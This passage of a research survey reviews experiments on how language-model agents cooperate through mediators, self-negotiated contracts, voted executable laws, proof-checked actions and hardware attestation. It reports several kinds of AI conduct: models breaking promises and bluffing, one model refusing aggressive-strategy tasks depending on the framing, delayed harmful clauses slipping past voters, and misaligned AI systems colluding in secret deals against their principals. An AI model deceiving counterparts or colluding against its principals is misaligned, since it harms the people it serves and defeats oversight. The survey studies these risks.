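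The design of the comparison may also explain the results. Agents under mediators and contracts could use proposals and votes to agree on a plan before playing, while agents under repetition and reputation had no such stage. Tewolde accepts that the study compares particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanisms, and that reputation may have done badly partly because the agents could not agree on a shared norm for interpreting the histories. The obvious next test would be to let the agents vote on such a norm.

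The experiments also included a Stag Hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together and neither gains by abandoning a joint hunt, so they only need to agree to hunt together. Contracts raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.33, but a simpler reputation system raised it to 4.96. GPT-4o's average rose only from 3.25 to 3.53 with contracts, and Qwen's did not improve. Tewolde and colleagues see a risk that contracts are too complicated for weaker models, especially in more complex games.

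### The quality of the proposals

How well a mechanism works depends on the mediator or contract that the agents design. CoopEval includes a sample prompt in which the winning mediator makes the same move whether one player delegates or both do. If that move is cooperation, delegating means cooperating unconditionally, and a player can earn 3 by defecting on its own instead of 2 by also delegating. To remove this incentive, the mediator has to defect when only one player delegates.

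In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80 to 89% of the proposed mediators made universal delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and Public Goods, mainly because of weaker proposals from GPT-4o in both games, Qwen in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2 in Public Goods.

The experimenters checked whether each proposed contract made cooperation at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did. In Public Goods, 94% of the contracts passed, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% did. The Trust Game was much harder, and only 50 to 67% passed for every model except Claude, which reached 83%.

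A contract needs a much larger transfer to deter defection in the Trust Game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the contract moves some amount t from the defector to the cooperator. In the Trust Game, a player who keeps the returns on a full investment earns 20 − t and a player who shares them earns 10, so t must be at least 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, anything above 1 is enough. A transfer that is generous in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore be far too small in the Trust Game, and a model that doesn't work out the largest gain from defecting will miss this.

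The Traveler's Dilemma has a similar problem. If the bonus for naming 5 is 1 point larger than the bonus for naming 4, then 5 is a best reply to 5. For 5 to be the best choice whatever the other player names, its bonus must be 2 points larger than the bonus for naming 4 and 3 points larger than the bonus for naming 2 or 3. Claude's contracts usually met only the first condition.

One good proposal was often enough, because the vote tended to select it. In most games, between 70 and 90% of matches had at least one proposal that every player approved. When a contract won the vote, all the players signed it at an even higher rate. Mediators failed more often than contracts at the final step, where GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate to the winning mediator.

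### How the models differed

Average scores against all six models, on the same scale from 0 to 1, show which ones could use the mechanisms.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
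| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The Gemini models did best overall, and reasoning made little difference to them. Under contracts they scored above 1, meaning they earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, and part of that gain came from other players' losses.

GPT-4o scored low partly because it tended to randomize. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it recognized that one move was best, such as delegating to a mediator, but gave the other moves some probability in order to "stay unpredictable". If GPT-4o delegates half the time and defects half the time while its partner always delegates, each player averages 1.5, because whenever GPT-4o defects, the mediator defects for the partner too and both earn 1. If GPT-4o always delegated, each would earn 2. Unpredictability helps in games such as poker, where an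 opponent profits from guessing a player's move, but in these games it only undermined cooperation. Asking for a probability for every move may also have encouraged GPT-4o to randomize.

Claude's weak result under contracts has a different cause. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice towards the occasional defectors, GPT-4o and Qwen. Almost all of the shortfall came from Public Goods, where Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. In the other three games, it averaged about 0.85 on the common scale, which is a good score. The spread of the Public Goods results is consistent with two repeats in which Claude earned nearly 1.5 points and one in which it averaged about −0.4. Since the lowest payoff without a contract is 0.5, Claude must have been paying the others in that third repeat. Qwen and both Gemini models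 averaged more than 1.5 points in the same game.

A single bad repeat is weak evidence about Claude's character, but it shows a risk of contracts. An agent that naively signs a contract can lose any amount the contract specifies, whereas the payoffs of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma limit how much a naive cooperator can lose.

Another model, GPT-5.2, read the agents' reasoning and recorded which of fifteen kinds of justification appeared in it. It left out the Gemini model without reasoning, which gave no explanations. The most common justifications were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, including when the agent cooperated. Influence and trust came up often under repetition and reputation but rarely under mediators and contracts, where they matter less. Fairness and the wish to beat the other player hardly ever appeared. These results partly reflect the prompt,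 which told the models to maximize their own points, and a written justification may not be what produced the choice. Still, the results suggest that the mechanisms worked without relying on goodwill.

### What the mechanisms take for granted

CoopEval's software enforces every contract for free and without error. Real-world enforcement may miss some defections. If a 1.5-point charge for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is collected with probability q, the expected charge is 1.5q, which deters defection only if q is above two thirds. Doubling the charge lowers the threshold to one third but increases the loss for anyone charged by mistake. Enforcement must also cost each player less than the 1 point they gain from cooperating.

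Large charges work only if players can pay them. One sample contract in CoopEval gives a player 18 points for one move and takes 3 for the other, so a player who alone makes the second move owes 21 points. No game in the experiment has a payoff above 20, but the agents had no budgets and could not default.

The contracts also depend on payoffs that one player can transfer to another, which lets them reach bargains that a mediator cannot. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which player A earns 1 by one move and 0 by another, while the second move can bring player B 10. If B agrees to pay A 5 for the second move, both end up with 5. No mediator could give A that much, because A never earns more than 1 in the original game. But if A's payoff were something like an attachment to a possession, B could not compensate A with a payment, and the contract would fail.

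Agents wrote these contracts by filling in a number for each move, which is much simpler than negotiating terms in conversation. Tewolde and colleagues left programs that read each other's code for future work, so CoopEval does not show whether the same models would have done better or worse with such programs than with contracts.

The scale from 0 to 1 counts only the players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues present the Traveler's Dilemma as two sellers setting prices, where the "cooperative" outcome is for both to keep the price at its highest level. A contract that raises the sellers' score is therefore a price-fixing agreement at the buyers' expense. Both CoopEval and Tewolde's later account warn that the mechanisms could support this kind of collusion.

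## Contracts negotiated in conversation and enforced by code or a judge

CoopEval uses fill-in contracts for a single round of play, whereas agreements between people or companies usually come out of conversation and cover actions over time. Someone has to turn the conversation into definite terms, and someone has to apply those terms as events unfold. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) uses CT-Bench, a board game in which two agents can bargain in plain language before they move, to test how language-model agents manage this.

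### A board game that requires promises

The board is a four-by-four grid. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two corners are green, seven of the other squares are red, and seven are blue. A player moves one square at a time and gives up a chip matching the colour of the square it enters. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing if it doesn't.

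The shortest route takes six moves, and a player that pays for all six finishes with 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70. The highest possible joint score is therefore 140, and Wyse and colleagues divide the actual joint score by 140 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

They used 80 boards of three types:

- On the 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On the 20 mutually dependent boards, neither player can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
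- On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

If the players never dealt with each other, their joint score would be 1 on independent boards, 0.5 on asymmetric ones and 0 on mutually dependent ones, an average of about 0.50 over all the boards.

On an asymmetric board where Blue needs one red chip, the possible scores are:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
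| No deal | 70 | 0 |
| Red pays for one of Blue's moves | 65 | 75 |
| Red pays for one move, and Blue gives Red 10 points on finishing | 75 | 65 |

If Red helps Blue, Red gives up one chip, worth 5 points, and Blue gains 75 points. Red therefore has no reason to help for nothing, but both end up better off than they would alone if Blue gives Red between 5 and 75 points in return.

In the main version of the game, players can't give each other chips, but one can promise to pay for a certain number of the other's moves, usually in return for a similar promise. Wyse and colleagues call this "pay for partner". A promise comes due only when the other player tries to enter a square, and the player who made it can then refuse to pay. Refusing is especially tempting near the goal. If both squares next to the goal are blue, Red can't finish without Blue's help, but by then Blue may no longer need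 Red.

### Tile, prose and points contracts

In some games the players could also negotiate a contract before anyone moved. They had up to eight turns to agree, and Red always spoke first. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B was the judge in all three forms of contract.

For a tile contract, the players agree square by square who will give a chip to whom. The judge turns their agreement into a JSON object, a structured list that software can read, and both players must accept it. One entry might require Red to give Blue a red chip for a particular square. When Blue moves to that square, the software transfers the chip, even if Red no longer wants to give it up. A player that owes a chip it no longer has scores zero.

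A prose contract begins with the same kind of negotiation, but the conversation itself serves as the agreement. At each later move, the judge rereads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the software transfers the chip.

A points contract covers only the final scores. Each player offers the other between 0 and 20 points, to be transferred if the player making the offer reaches the goal. The judge writes the offers as a JSON object, both players accept it, and the software moves the points at the end. The contract doesn't enforce promises to pay for moves, but it gives players a reason to keep them. In the example above, Red gives up 5 points' worth of chips and collects 10 points if Blue finishes.

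### What the contracts changed

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself. They told each model that it was a selfish agent and should cooperate only if doing so would strictly raise its own score. They also gave it the best route for each player, to test bargaining rather than route-finding.

| | Joint score | Both finish, all boards | Both finish, mutually dependent boards | Both beat their solo scores, asymmetric boards |
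|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 61% | 0% |
| Points contract | 0.78 | 62% | – | 10% |
| Prose contract | 0.75 | 57% | 46% | 9% |
| Tile contract | 0.89 | 79% | 79% | 6% |

Only tile contracts clearly raised the joint score. The models differed a lot in how often they broke unenforced promises and in how much a tile contract helped them.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint score, no contract | Joint score, tile contract |
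|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Wyse and colleagues report that models broke 32% of their promises on average. Qwen3-30B broke nearly all of its promises and scored 0.52, about what it would have scored without making any deals. GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models accounted for almost all of the improvement from tile contracts. Haiku and Maverick mostly kept their promises and had little to gain. Scout broke more than half of its promises but didn't benefit from the contracts, so broken promises can't fully explain which models benefited.

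A second version of the game, in which players swap chips immediately, gives better evidence that tile contracts work by replacing promises. Immediate swaps leave no promise to break, and in this version tile contracts raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84.

On asymmetric boards, the gains went to the weaker player, Blue. Under tile contracts, Blue's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red failed to find the deals that would have rewarded it. These deals were hard to find because of the game's rules. Red's solo route crosses only red squares before the green goal, and Blue has no red chips, so Blue can pay only for the goal on that route. To score more than it would alone, Red must switch to a route across blue squares, which it would never take alone, and have Blue pay for more moves than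 Red pays for in return. In 49% of the tile contracts on asymmetric boards, each player paid for the same number of squares, which leaves Red with the 70 points it could have scored alone.

Immediate swaps make such a bargain simpler. Red can ask for two blue chips in exchange for one red chip and keep its route, because unused blue chips also count for 5 points each. In that version, both players beat their solo scores in 20% of asymmetric games even without a contract.

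### Matches between different models

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. When Qwen3-30B moved first and there was no contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a tile contract, Qwen3-30B averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5, so keeping its promises no longer left GPT-4.1 with almost no points.

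Contracts did less well when GPT-4.1 was paired with Haiku. Without a contract, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises and GPT-4.1 kept between 70 and 78%, depending on who moved first. GPT-4.1 scored about 70 and Haiku about 62. With tile contracts both scored about 60, so GPT-4.1 lost its advantage and Haiku gained nothing. A contract that leaves out useful exchanges can be worse than informal dealing for a pair that already cooperates fairly well.

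Apart from these pairings, every match was between copies of one model, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Most of them played each board only once. Wyse and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 five times per board. The contracts ranked the same as with one run, but the share of games in which both players finished differed by 10 percentage points for prose contracts and by about 3 or less for tile and points contracts.

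### Why prose contracts did worse than none

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 46% of games with prose contracts, compared with 61% without a contract. The agreed terms were not the problem, since prose and tile contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game. These boards require four, two for each player, so the players still had to make some unenforced deals during the game.

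They accepted 0.7 of these deals per game after agreeing on a prose contract, compared with 1.4 under tile contracts. If each deal covered one move and the players kept it, the total would be 4.0 covered moves with tile contracts, just enough for both players to finish, and 3.3 with prose contracts, which is too few. Models that turned down a deal gave the existing contract as their reason 94% of the time in the prose games and 74% of the time in the tile games. Wyse and colleagues conclude that a prose agreement leads models to rely on it too much and stop looking for the other exchanges they need.

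Errors by the judge probably don't explain the result. Of the 1,155 moves it approved as covered by a prose contract, three were mistakes, in which it confused one square with a nearby one. That check leaves out moves the judge may have wrongly refused, but frequent wrong refusals would have reduced the number of covered squares, which was about the same as under tile contracts.

The difference may come from the step where the judge returns a list for both players to approve, because a gap in the agreement is easier to see in a list of squares than in a long conversation. Wyse and colleagues did not test this separately, for example by giving players a written list and then having the judge interpret the conversation anyway. They also report no test of whether a player could word its side of the negotiation to mislead the judge, although Glass's dictator game gave authors a similar incentive.

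### Bargaining over the terms

Confusion shaped one contract that two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated on a mutually dependent board, where neither player could finish alone. Red opened by offering a red chip for a blue square, where it would have been useless. Blue pointed this out, but also claimed several times, falsely, that it could finish alone. Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer as compensation. In the final contract, each player supplied the chips for three of the other's moves. On the routes they described, both would finish with 70 points, so Blue's bluff or mistake gained it nothing.

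The experimenters had GPT-5 mini label uses of ten bargaining tactics to study such behaviour more widely. Haiku appealed to fairness in 74% of its contracts, compared with 39% for the other models. In 17.5% of contracts, the Llama models argued that the other player depended on them, versus 54% for the other models.

Success in points contracts was measured as the points a player would receive when its partner finished, minus the points it had promised in return. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on an asymmetric board, its net gain averaged 7.4 points. Deadline pressure brought an average net gain of 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards but usually a loss on asymmetric ones. These tactics were not assigned at random, and an ultimatum is most credible from a player that can finish alone, so the figures don't show that a tactic caused the better terms.

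A harsh contract could still benefit both players. In one asymmetric game between copies of GPT-4.1, Blue needed a single red chip. Red asked for 20 points, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18 for Red and nothing for Blue. If Red supplies the chip, it scores 65 + 18 = 83 and Blue scores 75 − 18 = 57. Blue's principal would be right to accept, because Blue would otherwise score zero, but Red gets 18 points for a chip worth 5.

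Speaking first also seems to have helped Red, which secured about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where neither side had a stronger position. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on asymmetric boards, Red came out 12.9 points ahead in the contract when both players could see each other's chips, positions and best routes, and 5.1 points ahead when this information was hidden. Transparency helped the stronger player negotiate better terms for its help, so a principal in Blue's position would have reason to keep such information private.

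### Software that checks the negotiation

Software can also check the negotiation itself. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) proposed software that sits between two agents and checks each message against the rules of a negotiation protocol. For instance, it rejects an offer that refers to a past deadline and flags an offer that is worse for the sender than the sender's previous one. It does not check whether either side later carries out the deal.

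In the test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a joint value of 400. An even split of both goods is worth 300, or 75% of the best. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each negotiated in free conversation, with structured messages, and with structured messages that the software checked. Each model had 30 runs per condition.

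| Average share of the best joint value, in successful runs | Free conversation | Structured messages | Structured and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 84% | 83% |

In free conversation, both models got about the value of an even split. Structured messages helped Scout, but checking them added almost nothing to the average for either model. Checking did reduce the standard deviation of Llama 3.1's results from 0.152 to 0.083. Scout's fell from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance with 30 runs.

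In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is never worse than bidding anything else. With both models, the bidder that valued the item most always won. Scout's winning bid matched its true value in all 30 runs, but Llama 3.1's did so only once, ranging from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90 to the winner. If the other bidders bid their true values, the second-highest bid would be 65, so any of these bids would win at the same price.

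Three agents that had to divide five jobs succeeded in one of 24 attempts, and the planned comparison failed because the software gave every condition the same instructions. The paper also marks several of its own references as unconfirmed. The results are therefore only tentative evidence that checking messages makes negotiations more predictable, and they give little reason to expect that it leads to better bargains.

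### Agents that write and vote on executable rules

A contract binds only those who sign it, but groups that share a resource often decide by majority vote, so their rules can bind members who opposed them. Rehm (2026) studied such rules in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, using a simulated fishery where the agents write them as Python code.

Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish per round, from its catch or its savings, or it permanently leaves the game. Each round also includes the following steps:

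1. The agents discuss the situation, and each may propose one law as a Python function. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group.
2. Software runs the law on a copy of the fishery. If the law breaks the rules, such as by creating fish from nothing, its author sees the error and may revise it up to twice.
3. The agents see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of its immediate effects, and they vote.
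4. A law with majority support takes effect and runs automatically in every later round.

Rehm ran eight models, each with five random seeds, with and without the power to make laws. In the easiest setting, the lake holds 100 tons and can supply 50 per round, while the agents need 35. The group survived all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75.0% of runs with laws and 52.5% without. The difference was significant before correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211). The 40 runs with laws included nine more successes than the 40 without, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four of the nine. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

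Laws made no significant difference when fish were scarce. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, which supports a catch of 28 tons, enough for four agents. The group can avoid starvation only by using earlier savings or removing someone. Groups succeeded in 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them.

The main obstacle was getting removal laws passed. Across all three settings, 35.4% of proposed catch limits passed, but only 1.6% of laws to remove an agent immediately did. Many removal laws were also badly designed. In the harshest setting, 91 of the 118 laws that named agents for removal tried to remove two or more at once, although a healthy lake of that size could feed four. Giving the models more room to reason raised the success rate in that setting to 27.5%, and so did a starting treasury of 100 units. The reasoning models succeeded by removing members,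 while almost all the successful groups with a treasury shared it out.

The votes depended on when a law would act. Rehm took a real law from one run and changed when its removal clause would apply. Voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when the list of effects showed a named agent being removed at once, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In the delayed case, the test run showed no removal because the crisis had not yet happened.

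The voters' summary mentioned the clause, and so did two thirds of their written reasons in the delayed case, so they had not simply missed it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, approval fell to 35.4% for a delayed removal and 4.2% for an immediate one, so the gap remained. Adding a warning that named the future victim lowered approval of the delayed law to 32.6%, still far above the rate for an immediate removal.

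This replay used only one law, and its votes had no consequences, but it shows a weakness that an agent bargaining for itself could exploit. If models judge a contract by its immediate effects, a counterpart can make the harmful terms depend on a condition that is not yet true. A test run of the code will expose such terms only if it covers the situations in which they would apply.

### Requiring a proof before each action

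Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to cover those later situations. Their system lets an agent act only when it can prove that the action complies with the contract in every outcome that a model of the action allows. The paper contains theorems, a version of the proofs checked in the proof language Lean, and a worked illustration, but its listed contributions include no experiment with agents. Tests will have to show whether language-model agents can work within the system.

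The agent runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock, through which it must make every payment, booking or other protected action. It sends each request with a proof, and the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the request. Suppose i is the request's input, v is what the agent can see, and C is the set of conditions in the contract. D(i, s, s′) means that the action, started in state s, might pass through or end in state s′. The proof must then establish this:

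for every active state s that matches v and satisfies C, at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C.

Without the requirement that at least one s′ exists, the Airlock would approve any action that the model doesn't cover, because the model would contain no bad outcomes for it. The state may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the agent has to prove that the action will still be safe after a stated number of updates. The Airlock refuses the action if more updates than that have passed.

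In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires each hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. If bookings already total €1,800, the agent can't prove that a €260 booking is allowed, so the Airlock won't make it. The Airlock would likewise refuse to send the passport elsewhere, even if an email tricked the agent into trying. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee, which it pays to the agency once the agent proves that all three nights are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. It refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

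CT-Bench's tile contracts force a transfer that the players have already agreed on. The Airlock lets the agent choose its own actions but blocks any that the agent can't prove safe. It doesn't inspect the agent's reasoning, so the guarantee covers malicious agents as well as careless ones. The agent has to find the proof, and checking it is quick.

The guarantee depends on the contract, the Airlock's software and each tool's description. If a booking service can add a fee that its description leaves out, the trip may go over budget even though the agent's proof is valid. A contract can also omit something the family wanted. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, the contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

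Some terms still need a judge. In the travel contract, a language model that both sides choose in advance rates each hotel from its photos and reviews, and the Airlock records the rating so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. The proof shows that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is good, and a hotel could still write its description to impress the model. The agency's agent can also choose freely among the hotels that qualify, so if two are rated 8 and one pays the agency a commission, the agent can book that one every time without breaking any term.

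## How far the results carry over to more capable systems

The agents in these experiments played small games under rules that software enforced, and newer models have since surpassed most of the models they ran on. These conditions make some results look better than they would in real deals between capable systems, and others look worse.

### Programs that agents can read and networks that they can't

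In a program game, agents show each other all the code that determines their moves. A deployed language-model agent's moves depend on a neural network of billions of numbers, along with its prompt, memory and tools. In the SPARC test, some weaker models became much less accurate when the names in short Python programs were replaced with random strings. The numbers in a network have no names at all, which probably makes them harder for another agent to interpret.

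Showing code also doesn't prove that the agent runs it. This problem could not arise in the experiments, because the experimenters' software ran whatever program each agent had submitted. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that program equilibrium faces problems when players can't fully inspect each other's code, or when someone can change it after the inspection. They look to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that shield code and data even from the machine's operator. Such hardware can issue a remote attestation, a cryptographic proof that a particular program is running in a genuine protected area. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that the person checking the proof does not have to inspect the machine. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown from this protection of no more than 7% on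 one generation of Nvidia chips.

Attestation would be enough to run a version of Tennenholtz's exact-copy program in which each agent cooperates only if the other's attested hash matches its own. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. The hash would have to cover the prompt, the memory and the tools as well as the network. Kimi-K2's cooperative and deceptive agents, for example, were the same network with different prompts, so a hash of the network alone would have been the same for both.

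When two agents run different networks, attestation shows which network each one is running but not what it will do. The hardware's protection also has gaps. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, describes one system that protects the sensitive layers of a model but not the agent's tool calls or long-term memory. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that infer protected data from cache timing or memory access patterns.

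Schlegel and Sun propose using the hardware to make an agent forget. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The seller can show the information safely if the buyer's agent inspects it inside a protected area and the hardware deletes it when no sale follows. The same arrangement might help with the problem in RevengeBench, where access to a program's code helped other models beat it. An inspecting agent could read the program, report only whether it cooperates conditionally, and forget the rest. Schlegel and Sun develop the theory but do not test it on language models.

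The experiments with visible programs therefore overstate how much deployed agents could learn about each other today. The gap is smaller if an agent delegates its decision to a short program, as Kimi-K2 did, because other agents can read that program and secure hardware could attest that it is running. But this works only for decisions simple enough to write down in advance.

### Enforcement that costs nothing

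Enforcement in CoopEval and CT-Bench is free and reliable, so contracts look better there than they would where enforcement is expensive or uncertain. Both experiments also leave out the enforcer's own interests. Schlegel and Sun cite a result by Akbarpour and Li that many standard auction designs stop working if the auctioneer can profit from what the bidders reveal. A mediator could be similarly tempted. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who delegate earn 2 each. If the mediator secretly defects for A while cooperating for B, A earns 3 and B earns 0, so A would pay up to 1 for the betrayal. If B expects this to happen with probability r, delegating is worth 2(1 − r) to B, while defecting on its own is worth 1, so B should stop delegating once it thinks betrayal is more likely than not.

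Two misaligned AI systems could not ask a court to enforce a secret deal against their own principals, as two companies can with an ordinary contract. They would need another enforcer, perhaps a program on secure hardware that neither of them controls. Experiments with built-in enforcement therefore make such collusion look easier than it would be, and they do the same for honest trade.

The contracts in CoopEval and CT-Bench are simple. More capable agents could write terms for many more situations and so reach bargains that these contracts exclude. They could also hide harmful clauses more easily in such detailed contracts. The voters in Rehm's fishery were already much more willing to approve a harmful clause when it took effect later.

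### Goals from a prompt and payoffs in points

The agents pursued points because a prompt told them to. This is fairly realistic for agents that people set up with prompts, but a model does not always adopt the goal in its prompt. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game where each needed information that the others held. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the prompt told each one to maximize the group's total revenue. Several models still withheld information when other agents asked for it.

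Training can also make a model act less aggressively than instructed. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write aggressive strategies for situations structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused when the situation involved academics deciding whether to share their findings, but it stopped refusing once the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

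A system with selfish goals of its own would probably exploit others more often than a model told to act selfishly, and it would have no reason to describe its deceptions in a plan that the experimenters could read. The experiments with visible code therefore probably underestimate exploitation. The results on contracts should be less affected, since a good contract makes cooperating the best choice even for a selfish agent. But such an agent would search harder for cases the contract does not cover.

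### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Models' training data contains a great deal of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested how much a model's play depends on how the game is presented. Four open models each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves and had to answer with only the name of a move. The researchers then changed the prompt in steps. They removed a sentence that named mutual defection as the equilibrium, then presented the game as a neutral task without its name, then replaced each payoff x with 2x + 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Finally, they renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

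| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium not mentioned | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral task | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, new payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Moves called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but cooperated about half the time or less when the moves had other names. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds. The smallest model cooperated far more often when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task, so its defection depended on recognizing the game.

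Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated which move the smallest model favoured after each of its 32 layers. With the usual labels, defection was more likely through most of the layers. The probability of cooperation then jumped to 95% just before the end and fell back to 39% at the final layer. With the moves labelled "Circle" and "Square" instead, there was no late jump. By fixing the strength of a single pattern of activity in one layer, they could move the probability of cooperation from zero to about 93%.

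They conclude that a circuit triggered by words, rather than a lack of competence, keeps these models from equilibrium play. The evidence for the trigger is strong, but their own results cast doubt on the models' competence. The best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of 48 random games with neutral labels, and Llama-3-70B never did. They also claim that the size of the final correction predicts behaviour, but this doesn't fit their results for Llama-3-70B. Its last layer gave cooperation a probability of 82%, yet the model defected almost every time when it could reason step by step before moving.

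Reasoning weakened the labels' effect in all three larger models, and all four models are old, so current systems that reason before acting may be much less sensitive to the labels. CoopEval avoided the problem by using neutral labels. Experiments that use the familiar words may overstate how much agents cooperate without any device, and so understate how much the device adds.

Neutral labels don't fully prevent a model from using what it knows about a game. When Willis and colleagues disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as a trade negotiation and other real-world situations, the models still recognized its structure and used standard strategies from game theory. Future agents will often face situations that have no well-known solution like tit-for-tat. Kimi-K2's complicated and partly useless program for the Coin Game may be a better guide to how agents will behave in those situations than its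 tidy play in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Few runs and older models

Most of these experiments ran each match-up ten times or fewer. Small samples don't bias results, but they can produce differences that disappear when the experiment is repeated. If the true rate of an outcome is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.2 with 500. In Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), one model's cooperative strategies appeared to do better over 100 runs when moves sometimes went wrong at random, but they did 6 points worse over 500 runs.

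Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so the results probably understate how well today's best systems can read code and design contracts. They may also understate how well such systems can mislead a reader. Researchers have to run the same test on successive generations of models to see whether cooperation itself changes as models improve.

### The same test on two generations

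Willis and colleagues designed a protocol that others can repeat on new models. It works as follows:

1. A model writes 25 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. It sees no opponent's strategy or code.
2. A language model turns each strategy into a Python function.
3. A population of twelve players forms, each with one attitude. Everyone plays everyone else for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and draws a strategy at random from its attitude's 25 for each match.
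4. The software copies one player, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until all twelve players have the same attitude.

Steps 3 to 5 are known as a Moran process. Unlike replicator dynamics, it is random, so if all three attitudes earned the same, each would have a chance of taking over equal to its starting share. Willis and colleagues ran it 100 times for each condition, starting with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each of the others. In some conditions, every move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite one.

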